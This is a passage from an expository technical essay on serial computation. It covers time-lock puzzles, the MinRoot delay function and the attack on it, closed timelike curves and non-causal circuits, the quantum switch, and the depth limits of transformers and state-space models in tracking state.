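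In a time-lock puzzle, the creator multiplies two secret primes to get a number n, then publishes n and a number of steps, t. The solver starts with 2, squares it, keeps the remainder after division by n, squares that, and so on t times. With n = 77, the sequence runs 2, 4, 16, 25, 9 and then repeats from 4. Someone who knows that 77 = 7 × 11 can skip ahead, because changing the exponent by a multiple of (7 − 1) × (11 − 1) = 60 does not change the result. Ten squarings raise 2 to the power 2¹⁰ = 1,024, which leaves a remainder of 4 when divided by 60, so the result is 2⁴ = 16. The only known methods for anyone else are to do the squarings or to factor n. No one is publicly known to have factored a well-chosen n of 2,048 bits.

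In April 1999 Rivest set such a puzzle, called LCS35, for the 35th anniversary of MIT's Laboratory for Computer Science. It used a 2,048-bit n and required 79,685,186,856,218 squarings, though Rivest could compute the answer with about 2,100 squarings. He wanted the puzzle to take 35 years to solve, and he explained his estimate in *Comments and observations about timelocks and verifiable delay functions*. A 1999 computer did about 3,000 squarings a second and would have needed about 840 years at that speed. He expected computers to get 22% faster each year until 2012 and 7.5% faster each year after that, making them 65 times as fast by 2034.

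MIT's LCS35 puzzle went unsolved for 20 years. Bernard Fabrot, a self-taught Belgian programmer, finished it on 15 April 2019 after running an ordinary desktop processor for three years and three months, at about 1.3 microseconds per squaring. A team called Cryptophage finished on 10 May after two months, using a chip with reconfigurable circuits. A reply quoted in *GMP used during 3 and a half years to solve MIT's LCS35* (Åberg, 2019) says the team had reached 70 nanoseconds per squaring, almost 5,000 times the speed of 1999.

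Parallel hardware sped up each squaring, since squaring a 2,048-bit number involves many small multiplications that a chip can do at the same time, but it didn't reduce the number of squarings. Rivest told MIT CSAIL, in *Programmers solve MIT's 20-year-old cryptographic puzzle*, that the resources needed for one squaring had fallen much more than he predicted, but that the challenge of doing 80 trillion of them was still unbroken.

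This is encouraging but limited evidence that repeated squaring is serial. Rivest said he had no idea that anyone was working on the puzzle, so it may not have attracted much effort. Nobody has proved that repeated squaring is P-complete. *Cryptanalysis of Algebraic Verifiable Delay Functions* (Biryukov, Fisch and colleagues, 2024) cites a proof that finding a shortcut would be as hard as factoring n, but the proof covers only methods that use general rules of arithmetic and ignore how the numbers are written.

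Rivest has since set a new puzzle that takes 2⁵⁶ squarings, about 900 times as many as his earlier one. ScienceBlogs' *Ron Rivest publishes new time lock puzzle* (2019) reports that its n is 3,072 bits long. MIT CSAIL's *Time-Lock Crypto Puzzle, and Time Capsule of Innovations* predicts that the puzzle will last at least 15 years.

### The MinRoot delay function

A more recent attempt to rely on serial computation failed. The Ethereum Foundation, which supports the Ethereum blockchain, wanted a delay function for the public lottery that picks which participants propose new blocks. Its candidate, MinRoot, keeps two numbers u and v and repeats one round about 2⁴⁰ times. Each round replaces u with the fifth root of u + v, and v with the old u plus the round number, in arithmetic modulo a 255-bit prime p. The fifth root of x here is the whole number below p whose fifth power leaves the same remainder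 as x when divided by p.

Checking a root takes only three multiplications, but the standard way to find one takes about 254 squarings in a row. MinRoot's designers claimed that even 2¹²⁸ processors could not compute it more than twice as fast as an honest user. Each round adds the two numbers before taking the root, which prevents the shortcut that Rivest used for his own puzzle. Without the addition, anyone could replace trillions of successive roots with a single power.

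In April 2023 the foundation invited a group of cryptographers to attack MinRoot for three days. They found that the squarings within a round were not inherently serial (Leurent, Mennink and colleagues, 2023, *Analysis of MinRoot*). Their best method uses the fact that the root of a product is the product of the roots, so a table of roots for small primes also gives the root of any number whose prime factors are all small.

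Suppose p = 23 and the table has only the fifth roots of 2 and 3, which are 6 and 18. The number 17 doesn't factor into 2s and 3s, but multiplying it by the fifth power of a known number may give a product that does. The fifth power of 5 is 20 modulo 23, and 17 × 20 is 18 modulo 23, which factors into 2 × 3 × 3. The fifth root of 18 is therefore 6 × 18 × 18, or 12 modulo 23. Dividing this by 5 gives 7, because 5 × 7 = 35, which is also 12 modulo 23. The fifth power of 7 is 17 modulo 23, which confirms the result.

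For a 255-bit prime, most multipliers fail, but a machine can try huge numbers of them at once. Biryukov and colleagues measure time in units of one multiplication and compare several versions with the standard 256 units.

| Method | Processors | Memory (table entries) | Time units per root | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 1 | none | 256 | 1 |
| Small results only | 2¹²⁸ | 2¹²⁸ | 8 | 32 |
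| Small primes, parallel test | 2²⁹ | 2⁴⁰ | 13 | 20 |
| Small primes, fewest processors | 2²⁵ | 2⁴⁰ | 68 | 3.7 |

These figures leave out the time processors need to communicate, which could be considerable with 2²⁹ (about 500 million) of them. Leurent and colleagues doubt that anyone could build such a machine. Still, the attack refuted an assumption shared by several published designs, and Ethereum put its plans on hold although a company had already developed a chip for MinRoot. In *Statement regarding the public report on the analysis of MinRoot*, Herold, Kadianakis and colleagues from the foundation's own research team advised against using any delay function in Ethereum for now. They pointed out that cryptographers have little experience with attacks that use enormous parallel resources for a slight speed-up, because hardly anyone has had a reason to study such wasteful attacks.

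The attack shortens each round but doesn't skip any. At 13 units per round, 2⁴⁰ rounds still make a chain of about 14 trillion units. Leurent and colleagues also prove that the rounds must run in sequence if a random permutation replaces the root. They say that an unconditional proof for MinRoot itself, or any other real function, would require breakthroughs in complexity theory.

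## Computing without a fixed causal order

Ordinary computers, serial or parallel, run their steps in a definite order. The oldest proposal for computing without that order uses a closed timelike curve, a path through space and time that leads back to its starting point, so a traveller on it would meet their younger self. Kurt Gödel found in 1949 that Einstein's equations of general relativity have solutions with such curves, but nobody knows whether the curves can exist.

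### Deutsch's time loops

In *Closed Timelike Curves Make Quantum and Classical Computing Equivalent*, Aaronson and Watrous (2008) allow only a polynomial number of steps on each trip around a time loop, so any gain has to come from the requirement that the loop be consistent. They exclude the obvious use of a time machine, which is to run a long computation and send the answer back to before it started, because someone who receives the answer might then change the question. They also see no reason to call a computation of 10¹⁰⁰⁰ years feasible just because its answer arrives early.

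In 1991, the physicist David Deutsch worked out what this requirement could mean. A NOT gate whose output is fed back as its input has no consistent value, just as a traveller who kills her own grandfather has no consistent history. Deutsch resolved this by allowing probabilities. A bit that is equally likely to be 0 or 1 has the same probabilities after passing through a NOT gate. A state that a loop maps to itself is called a fixed point, and Deutsch proved that every quantum operation has one. In his model, the state on the loop is always a fixed point, and the programmer designs the loop so that this state contains the answer.

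Suppose a padlock has eight codes, 0 to 7, and opens only at 5. The loop tests the code it carries. If the lock opens, the code stays the same; otherwise the loop adds one, going from 7 back to 0. Any probability on a wrong code moves one place per trip until it reaches 5, where it stays. The only distribution that never changes puts everything on 5, so the loop has to carry 5 even though it tests just one code per trip. With a 100-bit code, the same single test would pick out one of about 10³⁰ possibilities. If no code opens the lock, the unchanging distribution is spread evenly over all the codes, and the user learns that none works when the code that comes out fails.

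Closed timelike curves, or loops in time, would let a computer quickly solve NP-complete problems, the hardest of the problems whose solutions a computer can check quickly. Bacon (2004) showed in *Quantum Computational Complexity in the Presence of Closed Timelike Curves* that a polynomial number of gates would be enough, even if each loop carried only one quantum bit.

Aaronson and Watrous need only one loop that carries one ordinary bit. On each trip, the machine tries a random code of, say, 20 bits. If the code works, the machine sets the bit to 1. Otherwise, it has a one-in-a-billion chance of resetting the bit to 0. If one code works, the machine has about a one-in-a-million chance of finding it on each trip. That is a thousand times the chance of a reset, so the bit is 1 at the fixed point with a probability of 99.9%. If no code works, the bit is certainly 0.

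### The power of a time loop

Aaronson and Watrous proved that computers with Deutsch's loops can solve exactly the problems in PSPACE. These are the problems an ordinary computer can solve with polynomial memory, though it may need exponential time. One example is deciding whether White can force a win within n² moves from a given position on an n × n Go board. PSPACE contains all the NP-complete problems, and theorists believe it also contains much harder ones.

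To solve such a problem, the loop carries the entire memory of an ordinary machine plus one answer bit. Each trip advances the machine by one step and leaves the answer bit unchanged. When the machine finishes, the loop sets the bit to the machine's answer and restarts the run. A run of a trillion steps becomes a cycle of a trillion states. Every state in the cycle has the correct answer bit, because the end of each run sets the bit correctly and no other step changes it. The fixed point gives each of these states the same probability, so the user can read the answer from any state they observe.

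Aaronson and Watrous point out that the circuit inside the loop needs only constant depth and AND, OR and NOT gates. Without a loop, such circuits of polynomial size can't even compute whether the number of 1s in their input is odd.

An ordinary computer can also work out what any such loop would do using only polynomial memory. If the loop carries p bits, it has 2ᵖ possible states, so it must enter a cycle within 2ᵖ trips from any starting state. The computer only has to store the current state and count the trips. The proof is harder for quantum loops, but Aaronson and Watrous showed that they have the same power as classical ones. If time loops existed, quantum computers would therefore have no large advantage over ordinary ones.

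A loop of unlimited size would be more powerful still. *Computability Theory of Closed Timelike Curves* (Aaronson, Bavarian and Gueltrini, 2016) shows that such a loop could solve every problem an ordinary computer could solve if it could look up whether any given program ever stops. No ordinary computer can work this out for all programs.

Some researchers take this much power as evidence against the model. Scott Aaronson has suggested treating the difficulty of NP-complete problems as a physical principle, like the ban on signals faster than light. In 2009 Charles Bennett and colleagues also objected that if a user feeds in a random mixture of problems, Deutsch's rule doesn't guarantee that each problem comes out with its own solution.

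Fixed points can also be extremely sensitive to error. Suppose a loop leaves its bit unchanged except for a one-in-a-billion chance of turning 1 into 0. Its only fixed point is 0. If the error instead turns 0 into 1, the only fixed point is 1. Aaronson and Watrous show that their construction survives errors much smaller than 2⁻ᵖ, a level that quantum error correction could in principle reach.

### Non-causal circuits

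Baumeler and Wolf's non-causal circuits must have exactly one consistent value, so a half-and-half mixture on a NOT gate doesn't count. The padlock loop qualifies only if exactly one code works. To find that code among eight, an ordinary circuit may need seven tests, while a non-causal circuit needs only one. But Baumeler and Wolf concede that a designer needs to know the number of solutions in advance, and counting solutions is probably harder than finding one.

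*Computational tameness of classical non-causal models* (Baumeler and Wolf, 2016) determines exactly which problems these circuits can solve in polynomial time. Its main example is factoring, which can be posed as a yes-or-no question, such as whether 35 has a prime factor below 5. The loop carries an answer bit (1 for yes) and a proposed list of prime factors. The circuit sets the bit to the correct answer if the list is right and flips the bit if the list is wrong.

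| Value entering the circuit | Value leaving it | Consistent? |
|---|---|---|
| 0, with 3 × 11 | 1, with 3 × 11 | no |
| 1, with 3 × 11 | 0, with 3 × 11 | no |
| 1, with 5 × 7 | 0, with 5 × 7 | no |
| 0, with 5 × 7 | 0, with 5 × 7 | yes |

This works because every number has exactly one list of prime factors, apart from their order, and a computer can check a list quickly. The same design solves any problem in UP ∩ coUP, the class of problems in which each instance has exactly one short, easily checked certificate, whether the answer is yes or no.

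The circuits can't solve any problem outside this class, because the consistent value is such a certificate. An ordinary computer can check a proposed value by running the circuit on it once and seeing whether it comes back unchanged. Only one value passes, and its first bit gives the answer.

A non-causal circuit could therefore factor the number in Rivest's time-lock puzzle and skip the squarings. But it probably couldn't solve NP-complete problems. A setting of the variables that makes a logical formula true is a certificate for "yes", but nobody knows of a short certificate for "no" that exists for every formula that can't be made true. Baumeler and Wolf argue that this modest power makes their kind of loop less physically implausible than Deutsch's.

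Even so, these loops would remove most of the serial depth from ordinary computations. For the chain of 1,024 hashes, a loop could carry all 1,024 outputs and one extra bit. The circuit checks each output against the one before it, with all the checks running in parallel. It flips the extra bit if any check fails and sets it to 0 if all succeed, so only the true chain is consistent. The depth is one hash plus a few rounds of combining the checks. An ordinary parallel machine can check a finished chain just as fast, but only after the chain has been computed.

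A loop can stay consistent even if people on it act freely. Baumeler and Wolf (2015), in *Device-independent test of causal order and relations to fixed-points*, describe three parties who each receive one bit and send one. Call them Anna, Ben and Carla:

- Anna receives 1 only if Ben sends 0 and Carla sends 1.
- Ben receives 1 only if Carla sends 0 and Anna sends 1.
- Carla receives 1 only if Anna sends 0 and Ben sends 1.

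Each of the three parties may copy the incoming bit, invert it, always send 0, or always send 1. Each of the 64 combinations has exactly one consistent outcome. For example, if all three copy, everyone receives 0. If Carla inverts while the other two copy, Anna receives 1 and the others receive 0.

With this loop, the three can always win a game in which each must output a bit that depends on the others' random inputs. In any fixed order, whoever acts first has to guess, and the group wins at most three-quarters of the time. Such a limit is called a causal inequality.

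Violating a causal inequality doesn't necessarily help with computation. *Quantum computation with indefinite causal structures* (Araújo, Allard Guérin and Baumeler, 2017) showed that an ordinary quantum circuit can reproduce a quantum version of this loop if it uses each party's operation three times instead of once. The same holds for similar loops with any larger number of parties.

Most circuits with feedback loops lead to contradictions. *Consistent circuits for indefinite causal order* (Vanrietvelde, Ormrod and colleagues, 2022) gives rules for designing many that don't, but leaves open whether anyone could physically build them.

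### The quantum switch

The quantum switch is the one arrangement in this field that physicists have tried to build. It applies two operations, U and V, to a system in an order set by a control qubit (quantum bit). U comes first if the control is 0, and V comes first if it is 1. The control can also be in a superposition of 0 and 1, in which case both orders contribute to the result.

Suppose we know that the order of U and V either makes no difference (UV = VU) or only reverses the sign (UV = −VU), and we want to find out which. If the control starts in an equal superposition and the system in a state ψ, the switch produces

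(|0⟩ VUψ + |1⟩ UVψ)/√2.

If the order makes no difference, the output state equals (|0⟩ + |1⟩)VUψ/√2. If swapping the order reverses the sign, the plus becomes a minus. Measuring the control distinguishes the two cases with certainty, so the switch needs each operation only once. A circuit with a fixed order has to use at least one of them twice.

Araújo, Costa and Brukner (2014), in *Computational advantage from quantum-controlled ordering of gates*, extended this task to n operations, which can run in n! orders. Their switch needs n uses of the operations in total, while the best fixed-order method known at the time needed about n². That method has n rounds and applies all n operations in each, one to the system and the rest to spare systems. For ten operations, the fixed-order method makes 100 uses and the switch makes 10, but both take about ten rounds. The switch therefore reduces the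 number of uses but not the serial depth. Araújo, Costa and Brukner note that the running time grows in proportion to n with either method.

The switch also saves less work than it first appeared to. Renner and Brukner (2021), in *Reassessing the computational advantage of quantum-controlled ordering of gates*, noticed that swapping any two operations in such a task can only multiply the result by a phase, a complex number of size one. A fixed-order circuit can build up these phases on several systems instead of reproducing every order on one. This takes about n√n uses of the operations for any version of the task, and about n log n for the only version that researchers have proved possible for every n. For 1,000 operations, ignoring constant factors, that is about 32,000 or 10,000 uses, compared with a million for the older method and 1,000 for the switch.

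Alastair Abbott, Mehdi Mhalla and Pierre Pocreau showed in 2023 that quantum control of the order never reduces the number of queries needed to compute a yes-or-no function of a string of bits. But in 2024 Hlér Kristjánsson and colleagues showed that, for noisy operations on n qubits, a fixed-order circuit that uses one of the two operations once must use the other at least 2ⁿ times to reproduce the switch exactly. This doesn't show that the switch solves any practical problem faster.

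The switch is a special case of a process matrix, a description of laboratories that assumes each obeys quantum theory but assumes no order between them. Araújo, Allard Guérin and Baumeler proved that computers based on process matrices can solve only problems in PP, which a randomised computer can answer correctly more than half the time, though perhaps by a tiny margin.

Their proof uses quantum teleportation, which transfers a state by measurement. For one measurement outcome, the receiver has the right state without any correction, as if it had arrived before the sender measured. An experimenter can therefore imitate a loop by discarding every run with a different outcome. With process matrices whose loops carry n qubits, the experimenter keeps a fraction 1/4ⁿ of the runs, so ten qubits need about a million runs and fifty need about 10³⁰. The bound is weak because PP includes the NP-complete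 problems. Araújo, Allard Guérin and Baumeler expect the true power of process matrices to be much lower.

### The photon experiments

Araújo, Costa and Brukner also proposed a way to build the two-operation switch with a single photon. A horizontally polarised photon passes straight through two beam splitters and meets U before V. The beam splitters reflect a vertically polarised photon, so it meets V first. Philip Walther's group in Vienna built such a switch, publishing the first results in 2015 and a further test of indefinite order in 2017.

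Physicists disagree about whether these experiments show indefinite causal order or only simulate it. Nikola Paunković and Marko Vojinović argued in 2020 that the experiments are simulations. Each device sits in ordinary space and time, and the photon can reach it either early or late, so there are four possible events instead of two. In their view, a real superposition of orders would require a superposition of gravitational fields.

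The main reply is that each device still acts only once. Araújo, Costa and Brukner imagine attaching a counter to each operation. Every counter would read one at the end, but none would record when the operation took place. Ognyan Oreshkov argued in 2019 that the operations are genuine but act on systems spread over more than one time. Testing for a causal inequality violation can't settle the matter, because the switch cannot produce one.

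The disagreement is largely about what counts as a single event, and it makes little difference to computing. Both sides accept that ordinary quantum theory predicts what the photon does.

### Quantum search

An ordinary quantum computer can put N candidate answers into superposition and test them all with one query. But a measurement then returns a random candidate, which is right with a probability of only 1/N. Testing all the answers at once therefore doesn't let the computer avoid sequential search, contrary to what many people believe.

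Lov Grover found a better method in 1996. Each candidate has an amplitude, a number whose squared size gives the probability of measuring it. With N candidates, the right one's amplitude starts at 1/√N, and each round initially raises it by about 2/√N. The amplitude gets close to 1 after about 0.785 × √N rounds. For a million candidates that is about 785 rounds, compared with an average of about 500,000 tests on an ordinary computer. The rounds have to run in sequence, because each acts on the state that the previous one produced.

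Christof Zalka proved in 1999 that no quantum method can do this kind of search in fewer queries. He also showed that the best way to use several quantum computers is to divide the candidates among them. With 100 machines, each searches 10,000 candidates in about 79 rounds. That is only ten times faster than one machine, whereas 100 ordinary processors would speed up an ordinary search a hundredfold.

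These limits apply when the only way to learn about a candidate is to test it. Peter Shor's quantum factoring algorithm is far faster than any known classical method because it exploits a repeating pattern in the powers of a number.

### Fixed points on ordinary hardware

Nobody has built a device that works like Deutsch's loops or the non-causal circuits, so machine intelligence can't currently use them to avoid serial computation. A program that needs a fixed point usually has to use each output as the next input until the value stops changing. The eight-code padlock takes up to seven trips, and one with 100-bit codes could take about 10³⁰.

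Parallel hardware can finish a loop sooner by using the same doubling that speeds up the Fibonacci calculation, but it needs a processor for every possible state of the loop. For a loop that carries 20 bits, about a million processors can run a million iterations in 20 rounds. A loop that carries 100 bits would need about 10³⁰ processors.

Other fixed points are easy to reach. If each trip halves the distance to the fixed point, 20 trips reduce the error by a factor of about a million. Some neural networks work roughly like this, repeating a layer until its output settles. The repetition is ordinary serial computation, so every extra trip adds to the serial depth.

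## From recurrent networks to transformers, and what fixed depth cannot compute

Before 2017, most neural networks for language were recurrent. A recurrent network reads a text one token at a time and keeps a running state, a list of numbers whose length never changes. At each token it computes

hₜ = g(hₜ₋₁, xₜ),

where xₜ is the new token, hₜ₋₁ is the old state and hₜ is the new one. The function g is a small neural network with the same weights at every step.

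This design suits state tracking, which means updating a record of a changing situation after each new input. The five cups from the shuffling problem have 120 possible arrangements and 120 possible shuffles, so g only has to reproduce a table with 120 × 120 = 14,400 entries. A recurrent network that has learned this table can follow a list of shuffles of any length.

### Training a recurrent network

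Recurrent networks are slow and difficult to train. A passage of 1,000 tokens requires 1,000 updates in a row, even though the training software has the whole passage from the start. The software can process many passages at once, but Vaswani and colleagues note that memory limits how many, especially when the passages are long.

Backpropagation also works poorly over long distances. To calculate how a token affected an error 100 steps later, it multiplies 100 factors, one for each update in between. If each factor is 0.9, the product is about 0.00003, and the network learns almost nothing from the connection. If each is 1.1, the product is about 14,000, and training becomes unstable. Long short-term memory (LSTM), a recurrent design from 1997, reduces the problem by letting part of the state pass through each step nearly unchanged. Attention avoids most of the problem because, as *Attention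 mechanisms in neural networks* (2026) explains, the error signal can go directly from one position to a distant one.

### What the transformer gained

Vaswani and colleagues compared the layers on three measures. Here n is the number of tokens, d is the length of the list of numbers that represents each token, and k is the number of neighbouring tokens that a convolutional layer combines.

| Layer | Operations in a row | Total work | Steps between distant tokens |
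|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | constant | n² × d | constant |
| Recurrent | proportional to n | n × d² | proportional to n |
| Convolutional | constant | k × n × d² | about log n to base k, over several layers |

With d = 512, as in the basic 2017 model, an attention layer needs about 1.3 million operations to process a sentence of 50 tokens, and a recurrent layer needs 13 million. For a text of 10,000 tokens, the attention layer needs 51 billion and the recurrent layer 2.6 billion. Attention therefore needs more operations than recurrence on long texts, but it can do nearly all of them at once.

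The basic transformer trained in 12 hours on eight graphics chips. It scored 27.3 on a standard test of English-German translation, while a recurrent system from Google scored 24.6 with about seven times as much computation. Dropping recurrence was probably not the only reason for the improvement, since a convolutional system, which also had no recurrence, scored only 25.2 with nearly three times the transformer's computation.

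### The TC0 bound

A transformer has no running state that it can update 1,000 times, which limits what it can compute. *The Parallelism Tradeoff* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2022) proves that TC0 circuits can reproduce the forward pass of any transformer with a fixed number of layers, as long as every number inside it has at most c × log₂ n bits, where n is the number of tokens and c is some constant. With c = 2 and 1,000 tokens, that allows about 20 bits per number.

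The proof relies on lookup tables. A table for a whole text would be impossibly large, but a table for a single 20-bit value needs only about a million rows, or n². A circuit of depth 3 can store such a table, with one AND gate for each row and one OR gate for each bit of the answer. The proof also uses the fact that threshold gates, which check whether at least a given number of their inputs are 1, can add up n short numbers in a constant depth s. The circuit for one transformer layer then works as follows:

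1. It looks up the attention score for every pair of positions (depth 3).
2. For each position, it adds up the scores (depth s).
3. It uses these totals to turn the scores into weights, and multiplies each position's numbers by its weight (depth 3).
4. It adds up the weighted numbers (depth s).
5. It looks up the output of the small network that follows attention (depth 3).

The circuit depth is 9 + 2s per layer, plus 3 to encode the tokens at the start. A model with 32 layers therefore has a circuit of depth 291 + 64s, whether the text has a hundred tokens or a million. The circuits are enormous, because a table for a pair of 20-bit values has about a trillion rows, but their size is still polynomial in n.

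The tables can hold any function, so the proof doesn't depend on the model's weights, and more training data cannot lift the limit. If a fixed-depth transformer could track five cups through lists of every length, TC0 circuits could do so too, and TC0 would equal NC1. The bound is proved, but the conclusion that the transformer cannot do this depends on the conjecture that TC0 and NC1 differ.

*The Illusion of State in State-Space Models* (Merrill, Petty and Sabharwal, 2024) points out that several more practical tasks contain the cup problem. A line of Python code can swap two entries in a list, and characters in a story can trade coins. In chess, a sequence of twelve legal moves can swap two pieces and leave the rest of the board as it was, so a record of moves can encode any list of shuffles. The chess result applies to a notation that gives only the starting and target squares. The usual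 notation also names the piece, which may make the game easier to follow.

Merrill and Sabharwal conjectured that any design as easy to run in parallel as the transformer has limits similar to those in their theorem. They called this the parallelism tradeoff. If they are right, the property that makes it practical to train huge models also restricts what those models can compute in one pass. They described the idea as speculative, and added that the restriction might help models learn by narrowing the range of functions they can fit, though they had no evidence for this.

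### Combining shuffles in pairs

The theorem applies when the number of layers is fixed and the list can be any length. A network can track the cups if its number of layers grows slowly with the length of the list. For example, if the list swaps positions 1 and 3, then 3 and 5, then 2 and 4, then 1 and 2, one processor can combine the first two swaps while another combines the last two.

| Cup in position | First two swaps move it to | Last two swaps move it to | All four move it to |
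|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 2 | 5 |
| 2 | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| 3 | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| 4 | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 3 | 5 | 3 |

For example, the first two swaps move the cup in position 3 to position 1, and the last two move a cup in position 1 to position 2.

In *Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata* (2022), Liu, Ash and colleagues showed that a transformer can use this shortcut. Each position starts with its own shuffle. It combines this with the shuffle one place back, then combines the result with the combined shuffle two places back, then four, so the stretch of list it covers doubles at each step. Danny Hillis and Guy Steele described the same method for parallel computers in 1986.

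Merrill and Sabharwal (2025) calculated in *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* that 4 log₂ n + 5 layers, with log₂ n rounded up, are enough to track n shuffles. By this formula, 32 layers can track 64 shuffles, and the 80 layers of Llama 3.1 70B can track 262,144. (The paper's introduction gives 107 and 440,000 because it leaves out the rounding.) A transformer might need fewer layers, for instance by combining three shuffles at a time using a table with 120³ (about 1.7 million) entries.

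Merrill and Sabharwal also trained transformers on the task, using the 60 shuffles that consist of an even number of swaps. These are as hard to track as all 120. They counted a length as solved if the best of several models was at least 95% accurate at that point in the list. The lines they fitted to the results show six layers handling about 23 shuffles and 24 layers about 310. Each doubling of the length took 4.8 more layers. Extra width helped much less. Doubling the width of the six-layer model from 512 to 1,024 added only about seven shuffles. If that trend continued, a six-layer model would need a width in the hundreds of trillions to reach 310 shuffles.

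Shallow methods can also require a lot more work. Merrill and Sabharwal show that a transformer with 2 log₂ n + 18 layers can determine whether a network of n points has a route between two given points. The transformer first records which pairs of points have a direct link, then which have a route of at most two links, then four, and so on. At each stage it checks every midpoint for every pair, which requires adding n³ blank tokens to the input. With 32 layers it can handle 128 points, but only if the input includes about two million blank tokens. With 80 layers it can handle 2.1 billion points, a limit the paper describes as practically unbounded, but the input would need about 10²⁸ tokens.

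### Where attention does better than recurrence

Attention is better than recurrence at following some chains. Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky (2024), in *Transformers, Parallel Computation, and Logarithmic Depth*, study a task called k-hop. The model starts at the last token. In each of k hops, it finds the previous occurrence of its current token and moves to the token just after that occurrence. In the sequence C D B C A B A, the first hop leads to B, the second to C and the third to D.

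A transformer can find the hop from every position at the same time, and hops combine in pairs just as shuffles do, so it needs only about log k layers. Sanford and colleagues show that a transformer with fewer layers would have to be very large, assuming a standard conjecture about distributed computing. The chain starts at the last token, so by the time a recurrent network reads the starting point, it must already have stored whatever the chain might lead to. Sanford and colleagues prove that recurrent models can't solve the task efficiently.

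Some kinds of state tracking need only a fixed number of layers, however long the input. To tell whether a light is on after several switch presses, a transformer can count the presses in one attention layer and then check whether the total is odd. Liu, Ash and colleagues show that tracking the position of a robot moving left and right between two walls takes only two layers. They also prove that fixed depth is enough for a large family of systems, which includes tracking four shuffled cups but not five.

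### State-space models

State-space models, such as S4 and Mamba, seemed to combine a running state with parallel training. They update the state by

hₜ = Aₜhₜ₋₁ + Bₜxₜ,

where Aₜ and Bₜ are matrices, or grids of numbers. The update is linear, which means it only multiplies the old state by fixed or input-dependent numbers and adds something to it. Two linear updates combine into one update of the same form, like the Fibonacci steps, so training takes about log n rounds instead of n. An ordinary recurrent network also applies a nonlinear function at each step, such as setting negative numbers to zero, and its updates generally don't combine this way.

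Merrill, Petty and Sabharwal proved that S4 and Mamba are nevertheless limited to TC0. S4 uses the same matrix A for every token, so t steps multiply the state by Aᵗ, and TC0 circuits can compute such powers. In Mamba the matrix depends on the token, but it is diagonal, so each number in the state has its own multiplier and doesn't mix with the others. Combining the steps then only requires multiplying ordinary numbers, which TC0 circuits can also do. Both models apply nonlinear functions only between layers, so the number of consecutive nonlinear steps doesn't grow with the length of the text.

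Multiplying diagonal matrices gives the same result in any order, but the order of shuffles matters. The Bₜxₜ terms preserve some information about order, but the theorem implies that this isn't enough to track five cups, if TC0 and NC1 differ.

In experiments by Merrill and colleagues, a one-layer recurrent network learned to track the 60 even shuffles at every length they tried. Transformers, S4 and Mamba needed more layers as the lists got longer, though S4 and Mamba never needed more than transformers and often needed fewer. The same happened on a second task, which also has 60 elements but which TC0 circuits can solve at any length. So the theorem can't fully explain the results. Either these models can't express everything in TC0, or training failed to find the solution.

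### Recurrent designs that escape the limit

Merrill and colleagues describe two ways to make a state-space model track the cups. One is to put a nonlinear function inside the update, which turns the model into an ordinary recurrent network and makes it hard to train in parallel. *M²RNN* (2026) applies this approach to language modelling, using a nonlinear network whose state is a matrix instead of a list.

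The other way is to keep the update linear but let each token determine a full matrix. A shuffle of five cups is a 5 × 5 matrix of zeros and ones, and multiplying two such matrices combines the shuffles. Merrill and colleagues trained a one-layer model of this kind to track the cups, and its updates still combine in about log n rounds. But with a state of 128 numbers, combining two full matrices by the standard method takes about two million multiplications, compared with 128 for two diagonal matrices. Long products of full matrices may also make the error signal vanish or explode, although Mamba's products of single numbers carry a similar risk.

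More recent designs use matrices between these extremes. DeltaNet, a linear recurrent model, multiplies its state by

I − βkkᵀ,

where I is the matrix that changes nothing, k is a direction chosen by the token, and β is a number also chosen by the token. The state stays the same except along the direction k, where it shrinks or flips by a factor of 1 − β. This factor is called an eigenvalue. Suppose the state holds two numbers, 7 and 3, and k points along the difference between them. With β = 1, the difference disappears and both numbers become 5. With β = 2, the difference changes sign and the numbers swap places.

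DeltaNet originally kept β between 0 and 1, so it could blend two cups but not swap them. *Unlocking State-Tracking in Linear RNNs Through Negative Eigenvalues* (2024) proposed allowing negative factors. This also helps diagonal models such as Mamba with simpler tasks, like tracking whether a light is on. The model can multiply a number by −1 each time the switch is pressed, which it can't do if all its multipliers are positive.

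One DeltaNet factor can make one swap, but shuffling five cups can take four. DeltaProduct, which Julien Siems and colleagues introduced in 2025, therefore applies several factors for each token. They reported better state tracking and language modelling than with DeltaNet, but using four factors per token requires four times as many updates as DeltaNet. RWKV-7, which Bo Peng and colleagues released the same year, uses a more flexible version of the DeltaNet matrix. They proved that a fixed number of its layers can track any system with a finite number of states, and they trained models with up to 2.9 billion parameters. These results show that the approach is practical at a modest size, but not how much state tracking would help the largest models.

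These designs weaken the case for the parallelism tradeoff. If "as parallel as a transformer" means constant depth with threshold gates, the conjecture is true almost by definition. But real chips need about log n rounds to add up the n terms in attention, so a design whose updates combine in log n rounds can be about as parallel in practice as a transformer and still track five cups. Neither kind of design can solve P-complete problems in a logarithmic number of rounds, unless P equals NC.

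Combining updates also works only for some kinds of state. Mozer, Siddiqui and Liu (2026) argue in *The Topological Trouble With Transformers* that a model can't train on all parts of a text in parallel if it tracks state indefinitely under an arbitrary update rule. The five cups are an easier case, because two shuffles always combine into a single shuffle that is no harder to describe. A situation described by 100 bits has about 10³⁰ possible states, and the combined effect of two updates may have no shorter description than the two updates themselves.

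### Input length and precision

None of these theorems gives the length at which a particular model will fail. Merrill and Sabharwal's formula implies that 85 layers are enough to track five cups through a million shuffles, and the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 has 80. The TC0 bound is therefore a minor obstacle to this task at realistic lengths, at least for a model that can devote all its layers to it. The bound matters more for problems with no known shortcut, such as evaluating a deep circuit.

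The theorem's assumption about precision is fairly generous to transformers, because it allows more bits per number as the text grows, while real models use a fixed number of bits, often 16. Earlier proofs that transformers can carry out any computation relied on unlimited precision, which lets a single number store an entire text. *The Computational Limits of State-Space Models and Mamba* (2024) derives the same limit for Mamba even if the number of bits grows as a power of n, so more precise arithmetic would not be enough to track the cups.

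### Whether training finds the shortcuts

Even when a network can provably represent a shortcut, training may not find it. Liu, Ash and colleagues trained transformers with up to 16 layers on 19 tracking tasks, using sequences of 100 inputs. On every task, including the five cups, the best of 20 runs got more than 99% of the answers right. But training was unstable, and some models got worse as it continued.

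The shortcuts also became less accurate on the light-switch task when sequences were longer than in training or contained a different proportion of presses. This is probably because the models counted the presses and had not learned whether unfamiliar totals were odd or even. An LSTM, which only has to remember whether the light is on, stayed perfectly accurate in these tests. It also learned the five-cup task more reliably than those models did when the training data left out many intermediate arrangements.

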